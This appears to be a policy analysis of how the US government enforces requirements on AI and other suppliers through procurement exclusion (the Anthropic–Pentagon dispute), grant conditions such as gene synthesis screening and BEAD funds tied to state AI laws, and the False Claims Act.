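The two courts also disagree about motive, and the disagreement doesn't come from the statutes' wording. Lin relied on the sequence of events. Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years without complaint, and officials raised the idea of a supply chain risk only after the dispute became public. Michael's four-page memo cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and on March 4, a day after the determination, he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The majority thought Anthropic's refusal of the term was a simpler and sufficient explanation, since the company had campaigned for AI regulation for years and officials acted only when it refused. Both accounts may be partly true. The memo's complaints about the press are hard to reconcile with a purely technical risk, but the department would clearly have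 wanted another supplier even if Anthropic had kept quiet.

Lin agreed that the department may buy from whomever it likes. She objected to the measures that went beyond choosing a different vendor. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for barring contractors from all commercial dealings with Anthropic.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a case database, still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November,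 and the exclusion under the 2018 act remains in effect for now.

### What the company, its rivals and its customers did

Anthropic kept the two limits. It had already given up most of the others in ordinary bargaining, so the threat of exclusion won the department no further concessions. The department did get what it wanted elsewhere. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of the break. In a staff memo that later leaked, Amodei dismissed that agreement's safeguards as "safety theater". Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that the department's chief technology officer said it had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work off Anthropic by September.

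Customers reacted before any court had ruled. More than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic, worried about the designation. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to the military. Anthropic estimated that a full ban would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". If that means at least $2 billion, the loss would be at least twenty times the most the $200 million agreement could have paid in an average year. Anthropic had a reason to estimate high because it was seeking an emergency order, and Lin's March injunction kept the full ban from having its full effect. In April, the D.C. Circuit described the company's situation as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm".

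An exclusion often affects more business than it legally covers. Justice Department lawyers told the California court that the section 3252 designation did not stop defense contractors from using Claude for other customers, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. A contractor may still decide that keeping Claude out of only its defense work costs more than dropping it altogether. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider this, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

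Several trade associations whose members compete with Anthropic filed briefs supporting it, as did employees of OpenAI and Google in their personal capacities. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, one of the associations, explains that software companies routinely license products with conditions on their use, and that the majority's reading could let agencies treat any condition they dislike as a security risk. Former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians later urged the full court to rehear the case.

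### Whose requirement exclusion enforces

A buyer can use its leverage to enforce whatever it wants, and the Defense Department wanted fewer limits. Its supporters make a serious argument that elected officials answer to voters for how the military uses force, and Congress and the courts decide what is lawful, while a supplier answers to neither. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, says that a company may criticize the government and refuse its business, but commanders can't plan around a vendor that reserves control over lawful uses of a critical system. A supplier's limits could also be foolish, or could change with its management.

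On the other side, an "all lawful uses" term rules out only what the law already forbids, and no statute specifically forbids most of what worried Anthropic. A developer often knows best where its model fails. If an agency can label a supplier a security threat for insisting on a limit, other developers will set fewer limits, including some that a later administration might have wanted.

The department had narrower remedies. If the danger was that Anthropic might change Claude in the middle of an operation, the department could have forbidden that by contract. In June President Trump imposed a similar rule on all vendors, with a memo that bars them from disabling or modifying a model that troops depend on unless the government approves. A contract term like that would not have settled the argument over the two limits, but ending the contract would have, without affecting Anthropic's other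 customers.

The hiring rules also depend on who is in office. In January 2025 President Trump revoked Executive Order 11246 and told the Labor Department to stop holding contractors to affirmative action, which federal contracts had required for nearly 60 years. An AI testing requirement that exists only in purchasing policy could disappear just as quickly.

Congress or a state legislature can make such a duty harder to remove by writing it into a statute, so that an agency can't buy a system that lacks the tests. The statute should also govern how officials exclude a firm that breaks the duty. In the Anthropic case, the official negotiating the contract also assessed the security risk, although the department's regulations assigned that assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. For the benefits vendor, an official outside the program should decide whether to exclude it, after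 giving written reasons and hearing the vendor's reply. The ban should end once an independent evaluator confirms that the tests are running again.

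## Attaching conditions to grants and federal aid

Universities, school districts and state agencies depend on federal grants but sell the federal government almost nothing, so grant conditions can influence them where debarment would achieve little. A grant condition can also reach their suppliers if it requires recipients to buy only from firms that meet a standard.

### From notice to repayment

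The Office of Management and Budget has general rules for federal grants, known as the Uniform Guidance. Under them a condition goes through these steps:

1. Notice. The agency puts the condition in the funding announcement and again in the terms of the award, so applicants know what they would be agreeing to.
2. Acceptance. The recipient signs the award or, more often, simply draws the first payment, which counts as accepting the terms.
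3. Passing the duty on. The recipient writes it into its own contracts and subgrants.
4. Reporting. The recipient reports on its work at least once a year. If it spends $1 million or more of federal money in a year, it must also hire an independent auditor.
5. Suspension. After a breach the agency can add stricter terms, hold back payments, refuse to cover particular costs, or suspend or end the award. The recipient can object and submit evidence.
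6. Repayment. If the recipient has already spent money in breach of the terms, the agency can reclaim it as a debt.

A recipient that falsely certifies compliance can also face fraud liability. But most recipients draw grant money as they need it, and no official approves each payment first. The agency usually learns of a breach from a report or an audit, after the money is spent. So a funding condition works more like the lawsuits over ambulance rides than like Medicare's prior authorization, unless the agency requires proof of compliance before it releases each installment.

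Suppose a state runs the benefits program and a federal grant of $50 million a year covers the administrative costs, including $12 million for the vendor. The grant requires an accepted test report for every version of the screening system, and the federal agency may withhold 5 percent, or $2.5 million, if any report is missing. If the vendor raises its price by the $600,000 that testing costs, the state breaks even on paying for the tests if skipping them would carry a 24 percent chance of losing the $2.5 million.

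The vendor loses nothing when the federal agency withholds money from the state, unless the state's contract passes the loss on. A vendor with $3 million in assets could absorb that loss only once. If the state absorbs it instead, it may have to lay off caseworkers, which would hurt the same applicants the tests are meant to protect. Federal officials know this, which gives them another reason to pay the state anyway.

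### Legal limits on conditions

The Supreme Court treats a federal grant to a state as something like a contract, so the state is bound only by promises it could understand from the law. *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), a case about highway money and the drinking age, set out the tests that judges still use. *The AI Preemption Executive Order's BEAD Strategy Faces Steep Legal Hurdles* (McGrail, 2026) summarizes them: a condition must serve the general welfare, give clear notice, relate to the federal interest in the program, and not violate another part of the Constitution. It also must not be so coercive that pressure becomes compulsion.

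For 25 years the ban on coercion had no practical effect. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the Court considered the part of the Affordable Care Act that expanded Medicaid, the joint federal and state health program for people with low incomes. A state that refused the expansion could have lost all its existing Medicaid money, more than 10 percent of an average state's budget. Seven justices found this coercive, and the Court allowed the government to withhold only the new money. South Dakota had stood to lose less than half of 1 percent of its budget, and it is unclear where between those two figures a potential loss becomes coercive.

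The 5 percent hold on the benefits grant would pass easily. It concerns the system the grant pays for, and $2.5 million is a tiny part of any state's budget. A threat to cancel a state's whole Medicaid grant over untested AI in its benefits office would probably fail.

In both cases, Congress had written the conditions. An agency has no spending power of its own, so it can add a condition only if a statute allows it to.

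The First Amendment also limits funding conditions. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down a requirement that groups receiving money to fight HIV and AIDS adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. The government may decide what its money pays for and refuse to fund a message it dislikes, but it may not use the money to control what a recipient says outside the funded program. In September 2025, a federal judge relied partly on the First Amendment in ruling that the Trump administration had unlawfully cut off more than $2 billion in research grants to Harvard. The government appealed.

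An agency can therefore require a university to test an AI system that a grant pays for and to publish the results. It can't require the university to endorse a policy on AI, or forbid its professors to criticize one on their own time. A condition on what a developer's privately funded models may say about politics would also be legally vulnerable. The ban on coercive conditions gives universities and firms less protection, because the Court based it on the independence of the states.

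### Open-access publishing

Research funders' open-access requirements, which make the resulting papers free for anyone to read, provide nearly the cleanest test of whether grant conditions work. Several funders required open access from similar researchers, but only some withheld money to enforce it.

In May 2005 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of medical research, began asking its grantees to deposit their papers in a free online archive. Grantees deposited fewer than 5 percent of eligible papers in the first months. Congress made deposit a legal requirement from April 2008, and in July 2013 NIH began to delay the next year's money for projects with missing papers. The Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, had required open access since 2006, and in 2012 it announced it would withhold the last installment of a grant, usually 10 percent, until the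 papers were free to read.

Richard Van Noorden reported the early results in *Nature* in April 2014. Wellcome had withheld payments 63 times in a year.

| Funder and rule | Share of papers that complied |
|---|---|
| NIH asks (2005) | Under 5 percent |
| NIH requires, without withholding money (by 2012) | About 75 percent |
| NIH delays payments (early 2014) | About 82 percent |
| Wellcome requires, without withholding money (March 2012) | 55 percent |
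| Wellcome withholds the last payment (early 2014) | 69 percent |

By far the largest increase in compliance came when NIH changed its open-access policy from a request to a requirement, five years before it began delaying grant money. After funders began withholding money, compliance rose from 75% to 82% at NIH and from 55% to 69% at Wellcome, so about three in ten of the papers that had still been missing were made available. Some of that rise would have happened anyway, because open access was spreading everywhere in those years.

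Vincent Larivière and Cassidy Sugimoto published a wider comparison in *Nature* in 2018, covering more than a million papers that 12 funders had supported between 2009 and 2017. About two-thirds were free to read. The share was around 90 percent for NIH and Wellcome but only 23 percent for Canada's Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council, which had asked for open access but did not penalize noncompliance. The gap overstates the effect of enforcement because medical researchers had a well-run central archive, which social scientists mostly lacked. The Canadian requirement also covered only grants awarded from 2015, so many papers in the sample were not subject to it.

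Depositing a paper takes perhaps an hour, though some journals charge a fee, and NIH's computers can match papers to grants and flag the missing ones. A duty this easy to meet and check needs only a mild sanction. A delayed payment would not produce 82 percent compliance with a duty like the benefits vendor's tests, which cost $600,000 a year. Requirements to file a document, such as a model card or an incident report, are more like the duty to deposit a paper.

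### Internet filters in schools

The Children's Internet Protection Act, which became law in December 2000, applies to schools and libraries that receive federal discounts on internet access through the E-Rate program. The discounts cover 20 to 90 percent of the bill. Recipients must certify that they filter out obscene images, child pornography and, on computers that minors use, other material harmful to minors. A school that knowingly violates its certification must repay the discount.

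In National Center for Education Statistics surveys, 74 percent of public schools with internet access used blocking or filtering software in fall 2000, just before the law passed. The share rose to 87 percent in 2001, 96 percent in 2002 and 99 percent in 2005. The condition can't account for the 74 percent that already used filters, and some of the other schools would have bought them without it, but few government requirements are followed this widely. The filters were cheap compared with the discount, and parents put strong pressure on schools to install them.

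In 2002 the Kaiser Family Foundation published a test of how well popular internet filters worked. At the least restrictive setting, they blocked 87 percent of pornographic pages and 1.4 percent of health pages. At the most restrictive setting, they blocked 91 percent and 24 percent. Choosing the strictest setting therefore gave a school little extra protection and blocked much more useful information.

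In 2018, the psychologist Andrew Przybylski and the internet policy scholar Victoria Nash studied actual exposure using surveys of adolescents in Europe, including Britain. Home filters explained less than half of 1 percent of the difference in whether adolescents had seen sexual material online. They estimated that at least 17 households would have to use filters to keep one adolescent from seeing it. School filters may do better because teachers are also watching, but almost every American school installed filters within two years of the law, so researchers had hardly any unfiltered schools to compare.

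The certification covers whether a school runs a filter and has a safety policy, but the Federal Communications Commission let local communities decide which filters were good enough. A grant condition requiring recipients to "use a tested AI system" would have the same weakness. Recipients would collect certificates, but the agency would learn nothing about wrongly refused applicants unless it also specified the test, as the redrafted benefits contract does.

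Librarians challenged the law on free speech grounds and lost in the Supreme Court in 2003. A library can leave its computers unfiltered if it gives up the discount, and a library that takes the discount can switch off the filter for an adult who asks.

### Gene synthesis screening

The research funding conditions most closely related to AI safety so far concern made-to-order DNA. A researcher sends a genetic sequence to a company, called a provider, which makes the DNA and mails it back. Laboratories can also buy benchtop machines that make it. An attacker could order pieces of a dangerous virus from a provider, and an AI model that could explain how to assemble them would increase the danger. To screen orders, the provider compares each one with a list of dangerous sequences and checks who the customer is.

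For years, providers of synthetic DNA screened orders voluntarily. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces the government's guidance from a voluntary "best practice" in 2010, through industry standards updated in 2017, to a revision in 2023. President Biden's executive order on AI that October made the guidance a condition of funding. In April 2024, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published the details in its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, which aimed to manage AI's risks so that biology could benefit from it. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that recipients of federal life-science research funding would have to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesis machines only from providers that followed the framework.

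The government regulated the customers of gene synthesis providers to change the providers themselves, most of which receive no grants. But a provider qualified by attesting that it complied, and nobody checked. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in its *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) that this reliance on self-attestation "permitted dangerous gaps", and recommended testing how providers perform under pressure.

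There was good evidence for the complaint. In 2023 Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered lightly disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 providers, and 36 of them shipped the order. Many of these companies belonged to an industry group whose members had promised to screen orders. Like the defense contractors' scores of their own cybersecurity, these untested promises gave little assurance, although here even well-meaning companies had screening software that was easy to fool.

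The purchasing rule was due to take effect on April 26, 2025. President Trump had revoked Biden's AI order in January, and on May 5 he signed an order on biological research that told the science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. Some large providers had published statements of compliance while waiting for the rule. The rule was in force for nine days at most, too short to show any effect on other providers. The new order also called for much heavier sanctions. A recipient that broke the new rules could lose its current funding and be barred from federal life-science grants for up to five years.

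The 90 days ended in August 2025, but the replacement did not appear until November 5, 2026. Wang (2026) describes the new policy in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of a report in *Science*. Researchers with federal funding must buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines from government-approved suppliers, which must verify their customers and screen their orders. The policy phases in over 340 days, ending in October 2027. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress.

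Endy also doubted that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which has to carry out most of the work, will get enough money to do it in time. Other biologists pointed out gaps:

- Suppliers need to screen only sequences of 50 base pairs (the "letters" of DNA) or more, and Esvelt thinks an attacker could order many shorter pieces from different companies.
- The rule covers only new benchtop machines. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old ones, but doesn't require it.
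- Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the policy applies only in the United States, and that there are other ways to modify a pathogen.
- A customer without federal money can still buy from an unapproved supplier.

A funding condition can't directly reach customers who don't receive federal money. Esvelt hopes that companies will screen every customer once they have to screen the federally funded ones, and that seems likely for a company that already runs the software. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects some effect abroad too, since foreign providers that want American customers will have to meet the American standard. But a small provider could decide to serve only customers who don't need an approved supplier, and an attacker would look for such a provider. NTI therefore asks Congress, in *New U.S. DNA screening policy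 covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, to extend the requirement to everyone. A June 2026 letter, reported in GEN's *Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), made the same request, and its supporters ranged from heads of major AI labs to AI skeptics.

The policy can be judged against targets from the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio. Its *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026) proposes that by 2030 more than 80 percent of providers should screen both orders and customers, and that 90 percent should correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. The second target matters more, given how many providers shipped the influenza fragments.

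A similar rule for AI could restrict grant recipients to models whose developers had passed an approved safety test. It would probably have less force, because publicly funded laboratories make up a large part of the market for synthetic DNA, whereas universities provide only a small part of a frontier developer's revenue. But the benefits vendor, which depends on public programs for its revenue, would have to comply.

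### Highway money and the drinking age

Conditions on states work differently, because the federal government is asking a legislature to change the law for everyone, including people the grant doesn't reach. In 1984 fewer than half the states had a minimum drinking age of 21, and teenagers were driving across state lines to drink. Congress passed a law withholding 5 percent of certain highway funds in the first year, and 10 percent after that, from any state that let people under 21 buy alcohol. South Dakota, which let 19-year-olds buy weak beer, sued and lost 7–2 in *Dole*. By 1988 every state had a drinking age of 21.

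The condition achieved full compliance with only a modest sum at stake. A state could comply by passing a single law, federal officials could check by reading it, and a state that did not comply lost the money automatically, without an official having to decide to withhold it.

The effect on deaths is less clear. Jeffrey Miron and Elina Tetelbaum found in 2009 that a drinking age of 21 reduced traffic deaths mainly in states that had adopted it before the federal law, and had little effect in states that acted under pressure. Reluctant states may not assign many police officers to enforce it. The age limit itself seems to matter, since Christopher Carpenter and Carlos Dobkin found that deaths rise by about 9 percent right after Americans turn 21. But a state that passes an AI testing law only to protect its highway money could give its attorney general no staff to enforce it. Even Colorado,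 which wanted its law, funded less than half a post to enforce it.

Recipients can also stop complying once a condition is removed. A 1966 law let the federal government cut highway funds for states that did not require motorcycle helmets, and by 1975 nearly every state required them. Congress removed the penalty in 1976, and more than 20 states repealed or weakened their helmet laws within a few years. The federal contractors in Conrad Miller's study kept hiring more Black workers after their duty lapsed because they had learned a better hiring method, but states had learned nothing they wanted to keep from the helmet condition.

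### Broadband money and state AI laws

The largest funding condition on AI so far works against state safety requirements. The Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD) is a $42.45 billion fund that Congress created in 2021 to bring fast internet to places without it. The Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) runs it. In June 2025, NTIA made states choose cheaper technology, including satellites, which left about $21 billion unused. States had hoped to spend this "non-deployment" money on needs such as training, telehealth and devices.

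The executive order of December 11, 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), gave the Commerce Department 90 days to list "onerous" state AI laws and issue a notice making states with such laws ineligible for the leftover money, as far as federal law allows. It also told every agency to consider whether its discretionary grants could require states either not to pass conflicting AI laws or to sign a binding agreement not to enforce them during the grant.

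The order exempts state laws on child safety and on how states buy AI, but only from the bill that the White House was to draft for Congress. The order's funding section contains no exemptions. The White House has said separately that it wouldn't target laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud, but a state couldn't enforce that statement in court.

#### The administration's reasons

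The order argues that American companies are racing foreign adversaries and need to innovate without "cumbersome regulation". It says that fifty different sets of state rules make compliance harder, especially for start-ups, and that some state laws regulate conduct beyond the state's borders. In the administration's view, other state laws push developers to build ideological bias into their models. The order's example is Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", which the state has since replaced. The order links these laws to broadband on the theory that people want fast connections partly to use AI, so laws that hold AI back also make the new networks less valuable.

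The argument about fifty sets of rules is the strongest of these. A frontier developer releases one model for the whole country, and a start-up with ten employees can't follow every legislature. But that argument supports a national standard, which Congress hasn't passed. Until it does, the condition would remove state requirements without replacing them. The California, New York and Illinois laws are also fairly similar, and they impose little or nothing on small developers. The broadband theory is weak because it would let NTIA use the money against any state law that affects something people do online.

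#### The legal objections

McGrail, who works for an advocacy group that supports AI safety laws, argues that the administration would lose on the text of the broadband statute. The statute divides the money among the states by a formula and redistributes any unused money by the same formula. NTIA may check whether a state's spending plan is in the "public interest" and fits the program, but that phrase appears alongside a list of uses such as laying cable and mapping coverage, and the statute never mentions AI. McGrail adds that if NTIA could refuse a state its share over AI policy, it could do the same over the state's cryptocurrency rules.

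Even if the text is ambiguous, courts expect Congress to clearly authorize an agency power this large or a grant condition that intrudes on the states' ordinary lawmaking. These are the notice rules from *Dole*, and the condition seems to fail them unless a court reads "public interest" very broadly.

McGrail doesn't expect the coercion argument to succeed. West Virginia, among the most exposed states, would lose about 2.8 percent of one year's budget, far below the figure in *NFIB*.

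A state could have the better reading of the law and still lose, because Congress exempted NTIA's broadband decisions from the usual law on challenging agencies. Challenges go to one federal court in Washington, which must uphold a decision unless it involved corruption, fraud or similar misconduct. States would have to persuade the judges that a notice outside the agency's powers isn't a decision under the statute, or that the limits on review don't cover constitutional claims. The administration also faces a procedural obstacle. The Congressional Record (2025) contains a GAO decision that NTIA's June 2025 notice was a "rule", which an agency must send to Congress before it takes effect. A notice on AI laws would probably be a rule too.

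#### A notice that has not arrived

The Commerce Department missed its March 11, 2026 deadline for both the list of onerous laws and the notice (Axios, *AI+ Government*, 2026). NTIA's head, Arielle Roth, said the agency needed more time to review comments on how to spend the money (Broadband Breakfast, *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding*). In April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised the guidance within two months (Community Networks, *Lawmakers Press Trump Admin To Stop Waffling On BEAD ‘Non Deployment Funds’*, 2026).

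On June 30 Roth told a House subcommittee that the guidance would come "this summer" but that there was "no final decision" on the AI condition, according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). By then NTIA had approved the construction plans of every state except California and Illinois. Representative Nanette Barragán doubted that this was a coincidence. Roth denied treating California differently, and NTIA approved both plans by early September.

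On September 3 NTIA announced that it would spend part of the $21 billion on a new round of construction and deal with other uses later (Roll Call, *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants*, 2026). A day later the agency said that more guidance wasn't coming soon (Neenan, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*, 2026). On September 30 states were still waiting, and six senators from both parties and an independent wrote to Lutnick to ask for the guidance (Keith, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, 2026).

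So for most of a year the condition was a threat without a rule to implement it. A state could not look up which laws counted as onerous, and without a decision from NTIA it had little to challenge in court.

#### What legislators did

The threat still changed some votes. In Missouri, Republican state senator Joe Nicola sponsored a bill that would always hold a person or organization liable for harm caused by an AI system. Missouri Independent's *Missouri AI regulations stall as lawmakers fear loss of rural broadband funds* (2026) reports that the bill stalled in the state senate because lawmakers feared losing about $900 million in leftover broadband money. One Republican senator read Trump's whole order aloud during the debate. Nicola replied that "an executive order is not law", but called the money the primary source of opposition. House Republican Louis Riggs told colleagues that passing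 restrictions on AI would "literally cost us $900 million".

Missouri's legislators were implicitly making a break-even calculation. With $900 million at stake, a 2 percent chance of losing the money is an expected loss of $18 million. The benefit of a clearer liability rule is hard to quantify, and it would go to people who don't yet know that they will be harmed.

In Virginia, more than $800 million in broadband money was at risk. Cardinal News (2026) reports that Cliff Hayes, the Democratic chair of a House committee on technology, announced that no AI bill could jeopardize the money. His committee postponed bills on companion chatbots and on health insurers' use of AI until the next year. Michelle Maldonado, who sponsored one of the chatbot bills, blamed the order's "chilling effect". Another sponsor, Saddam Salim, thought colleagues were using the order as a "smoke screen" for their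 own caution.

The evidence from Louisiana is weaker. The Center Square (2026) reported that state officials and a conservative policy group warned that the state could lose roughly $800 million while legislators were considering at least 23 AI bills. Some sponsors said they planned to amend their bills, but the report doesn't link those plans to the possible loss of funds.

Federal pressure on states went beyond money. The Daily Signal's *White House Strong-Arms 2 More States on AI* reports that the White House intervened directly in Nicola's bill, and MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* lists frontier AI bills in Nebraska, Florida and Utah that stalled or changed after some form of federal pressure. Some legislators also had their own doubts. Jamie Burger, the Missouri senator who read out the order, questioned whether one state could regulate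 something that crosses state lines so easily.

Elsewhere the threat had little effect. The Associated Press reported that legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and that by June the White House had given no sign of withholding money from anyone. Illinois passed its frontier law almost unanimously. Texas, which had been allocated up to $3.3 billion, kept its AI act, and legislators from both parties defended it, according to The Texas Tribune. Nicola told his colleagues that Texas had passed its act without losing any money.

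The pattern fits how much money each state stood to lose and how much support its bill had. In Missouri and Virginia, a lot of money was at stake, support for the bills was divided or lukewarm, and a single committee or a few senators could stop them. In Illinois, nearly everyone wanted the law. Counting bills also misses those that legislators never wrote, or wrote more narrowly, because of the money.

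California faced different conditions under the same program. In early November 2026 it accepted $1.4 billion for broadband construction over the objections of consumer advocates, who feared that the terms would in effect cancel its net neutrality law, which bars internet companies from favoring some traffic over other traffic. Neenan (2026) reported in *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* that the state still wanted to enforce that law. Neenan (2026) also reported, in *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions*, that a letter from the state's utility regulator disputing the terms did not change NTIA's position. If a state takes the money while rejecting the terms and a court later rules against it, it may have to choose between giving up its law and repaying money it has already spent.

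A later administration could use the same device for the opposite purpose and make broadband or research money depend on a state having an AI testing law. McGrail's objections would also apply to that condition, because the broadband statute doesn't mention AI testing either. Congress would have to write the condition itself, as it did for the drinking age.

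## Making a false promise of compliance costly: the False Claims Act

A contractor or grant recipient that breaks a safety requirement may lie about it to keep its funding. The False Claims Act makes that lie expensive. Like a fiscal control, the Act applies only to those that deal in federal money. But it imposes liability, which the Justice Department or a whistleblower has to establish in court, usually years after the government paid.

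### What the government has to prove

Someone must first have made a claim, which the U.S. Code's *False claims* section defines as a request for money made to a federal official, or to a contractor or grantee that is spending federal money on a federal program. The Act would therefore cover the benefits vendor whether it billed a federal agency or a state that paid it from a federal grant. A firm is also liable if it causes someone else to make a false claim, so a developer can be liable without billing the government itself.

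The claim must be false. This is easy to show if the vendor's invoice lists a test report that doesn't exist, and harder if the invoice says only "screening services, March, $1 million". The Supreme Court considered a bill that didn't mention a breach in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016). A teenager in Massachusetts had died of a seizure after treatment at a mental health clinic where most of the staff who treated her lacked the required license or supervision. The clinic had billed Medicaid using codes for therapy and for particular types of staff. The Court held unanimously that such a bill can be false, at least when it makes specific representations about the service and omits a breach that makes them "misleading half-truths".

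An invoice that only requests payment may not meet that test. The redrafted benefits contract avoids this problem by requiring the vendor to list on each invoice every version in use and the accepted report for each, so the invoice contains a statement that is either true or false.

The firm must also have acted knowingly, which under the statute means with actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard of the truth. The government need not prove an intent to defraud, but ordinary carelessness isn't enough. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), pharmacies had sold drugs to many customers at a discount while reporting higher prices to Medicare and Medicaid as their "usual and customary" ones. A lower court had ruled for the pharmacies because a reasonable person could have read that phrase their way. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that knowledge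 depends on what the defendant itself believed when it made the claim.

This matters for AI contracts, which are full of vague words. If a vendor promised "adequate" testing and its engineers wrote to each other that the testing was nowhere near adequate, the vendor can't escape liability by finding an expert who would have called it adequate. A vendor that sincerely thought its testing was adequate is not liable, even if it was wrong.

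One employee may skip the tests while another prepares the invoice in good faith. In a 2010 case against the contractor SAIC, the D.C. Circuit ruled that a jury may not combine what several innocent employees knew and treat it as the company's knowledge. An agency can deal with this by having the person in charge of testing sign the statement that accompanies each invoice.

If the government proves all this, and that the lie was material, the firm owes triple damages plus a penalty of $14,308 to $28,619 for each false claim, as adjusted for inflation in 2025. A firm can have its damages reduced from triple to double if it cooperates fully and reports its own violation within 30 days of learning of it and before any case or investigation it knows of.

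Penalties can far exceed damages when there are many small claims. Morrison Foerster's *True Facts About False Claims* (2026) describes a $1.64 billion award against the drug maker Janssen as the largest ever to follow a jury trial under the Act. About $1.28 billion of it was penalties, at $8,000 for each of nearly 160,000 claims. The benefits vendor sends only 12 invoices a year, but if it billed separately for each of its 40,000 applicants, the minimum penalty would be $572 million. A judge would almost certainly reduce that as an excessive fine.

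### When the agency knew and paid anyway

These cases often fail on materiality. The statute defines a material statement as one with a natural tendency to influence payment, but in *Escobar* the Supreme Court called the standard "demanding" and said that minor breaches don't meet it. Judges consider whether the requirement was central to the deal and how the government has treated similar breaches. The Court wrote that if the government pays a claim in full despite actually knowing of the violation, that is "very strong evidence" that the requirement is not material.

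The reasoning is that a lie can't have affected the decision of a buyer who knew the truth and paid the same price. The result can still be harsh, as a case about highway guardrails showed. Trinity Industries made a steel end piece for guardrails, meant to absorb the force of a crash. In 2005 it narrowed one part of it without telling the Federal Highway Administration, which decides whether states can buy such equipment with federal money. A competitor, Joshua Harman, discovered the change, told the agency and sued as a whistleblower. A jury found fraud, and the judgment was $663 million.

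The agency had known of the change since 2012 and had kept the product eligible throughout. It confirmed this in a 2014 memo, shortly before the trial. The Fifth Circuit threw out the whole judgment in 2017, mainly because of that record. The court did not have to decide whether the end piece was safe, as the agency maintained and critics disputed.

The government's conduct supported the opposite conclusion in a case against Triple Canopy, which supplied guards for an air base in Iraq. The guards had to pass a marksmanship test. According to the government, many could not, and a supervisor filled in false scorecards for them. In its invoices, the company stated only that it had supplied guards. The Fourth Circuit held in 2017 that the omission could be material, partly because the government had declined to renew the contract and had joined the lawsuit. The court also reasoned that guards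 in a war zone obviously must be able to shoot straight, whether or not the contract says so, and that the company was unlikely to have faked the scores if it thought they didn't matter. Triple Canopy later settled for $2.6 million.

Suppose the benefits agency discovers in April that the vendor has no report for the version it ran in March, but pays every invoice in full until December because it has no other vendor. The invoices from April on are then nearly useless in a fraud case, and the vendor will cite the agency's payments to argue that the tests didn't matter for the earlier invoices either. If the agency instead takes the 10 percent deduction each month and records why, those records and deductions become evidence that the tests mattered. An agency that only suspects a violation can pay with less risk to its case, because courts distinguish hearing an allegation from knowing that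 it is true. It should still reserve its rights in writing if it pays while it investigates.

A formal waiver has a similar effect. If a senior official excuses the vendor from one month's tests, skipping those tests is not fraud, and it shouldn't be.

Many drafters try to settle materiality in advance by declaring a term material. The Office of Management and Budget's memo on language models does this for the disclosures it requires. In *Escobar*, the Court held that such a label is relevant but "not automatically dispositive". If the label were decisive, the government could label every rule in the federal code a condition of payment and sue over any that a contractor broke. A label helps most when it is attached to only a few terms and officials act on it. For the testing duty, refusing to pay even one invoice because of a breach would probably be stronger evidence of materiality than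 emphatic contract wording.

### Whistleblowers

A vendor's engineers can see internal practices that an agency can't easily inspect, and the Act rewards them for suing. Under the U.S. Code, the complaint stays under seal for at least 60 days, hidden from the public and the defendant, while the Justice Department investigates and decides whether to join. Judges often extend this period. The whistleblower receives 15 to 25 percent of the money recovered if the government joins and 25 to 30 percent if it doesn't. An employer that retaliates must reinstate the whistleblower with double back pay.

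The law also guards against opportunists. Only the first person to file can bring a case on a given set of facts, the court can reduce a whistleblower's share of the recovery if they planned the fraud, and the government can have a suit dismissed over the whistleblower's objection.

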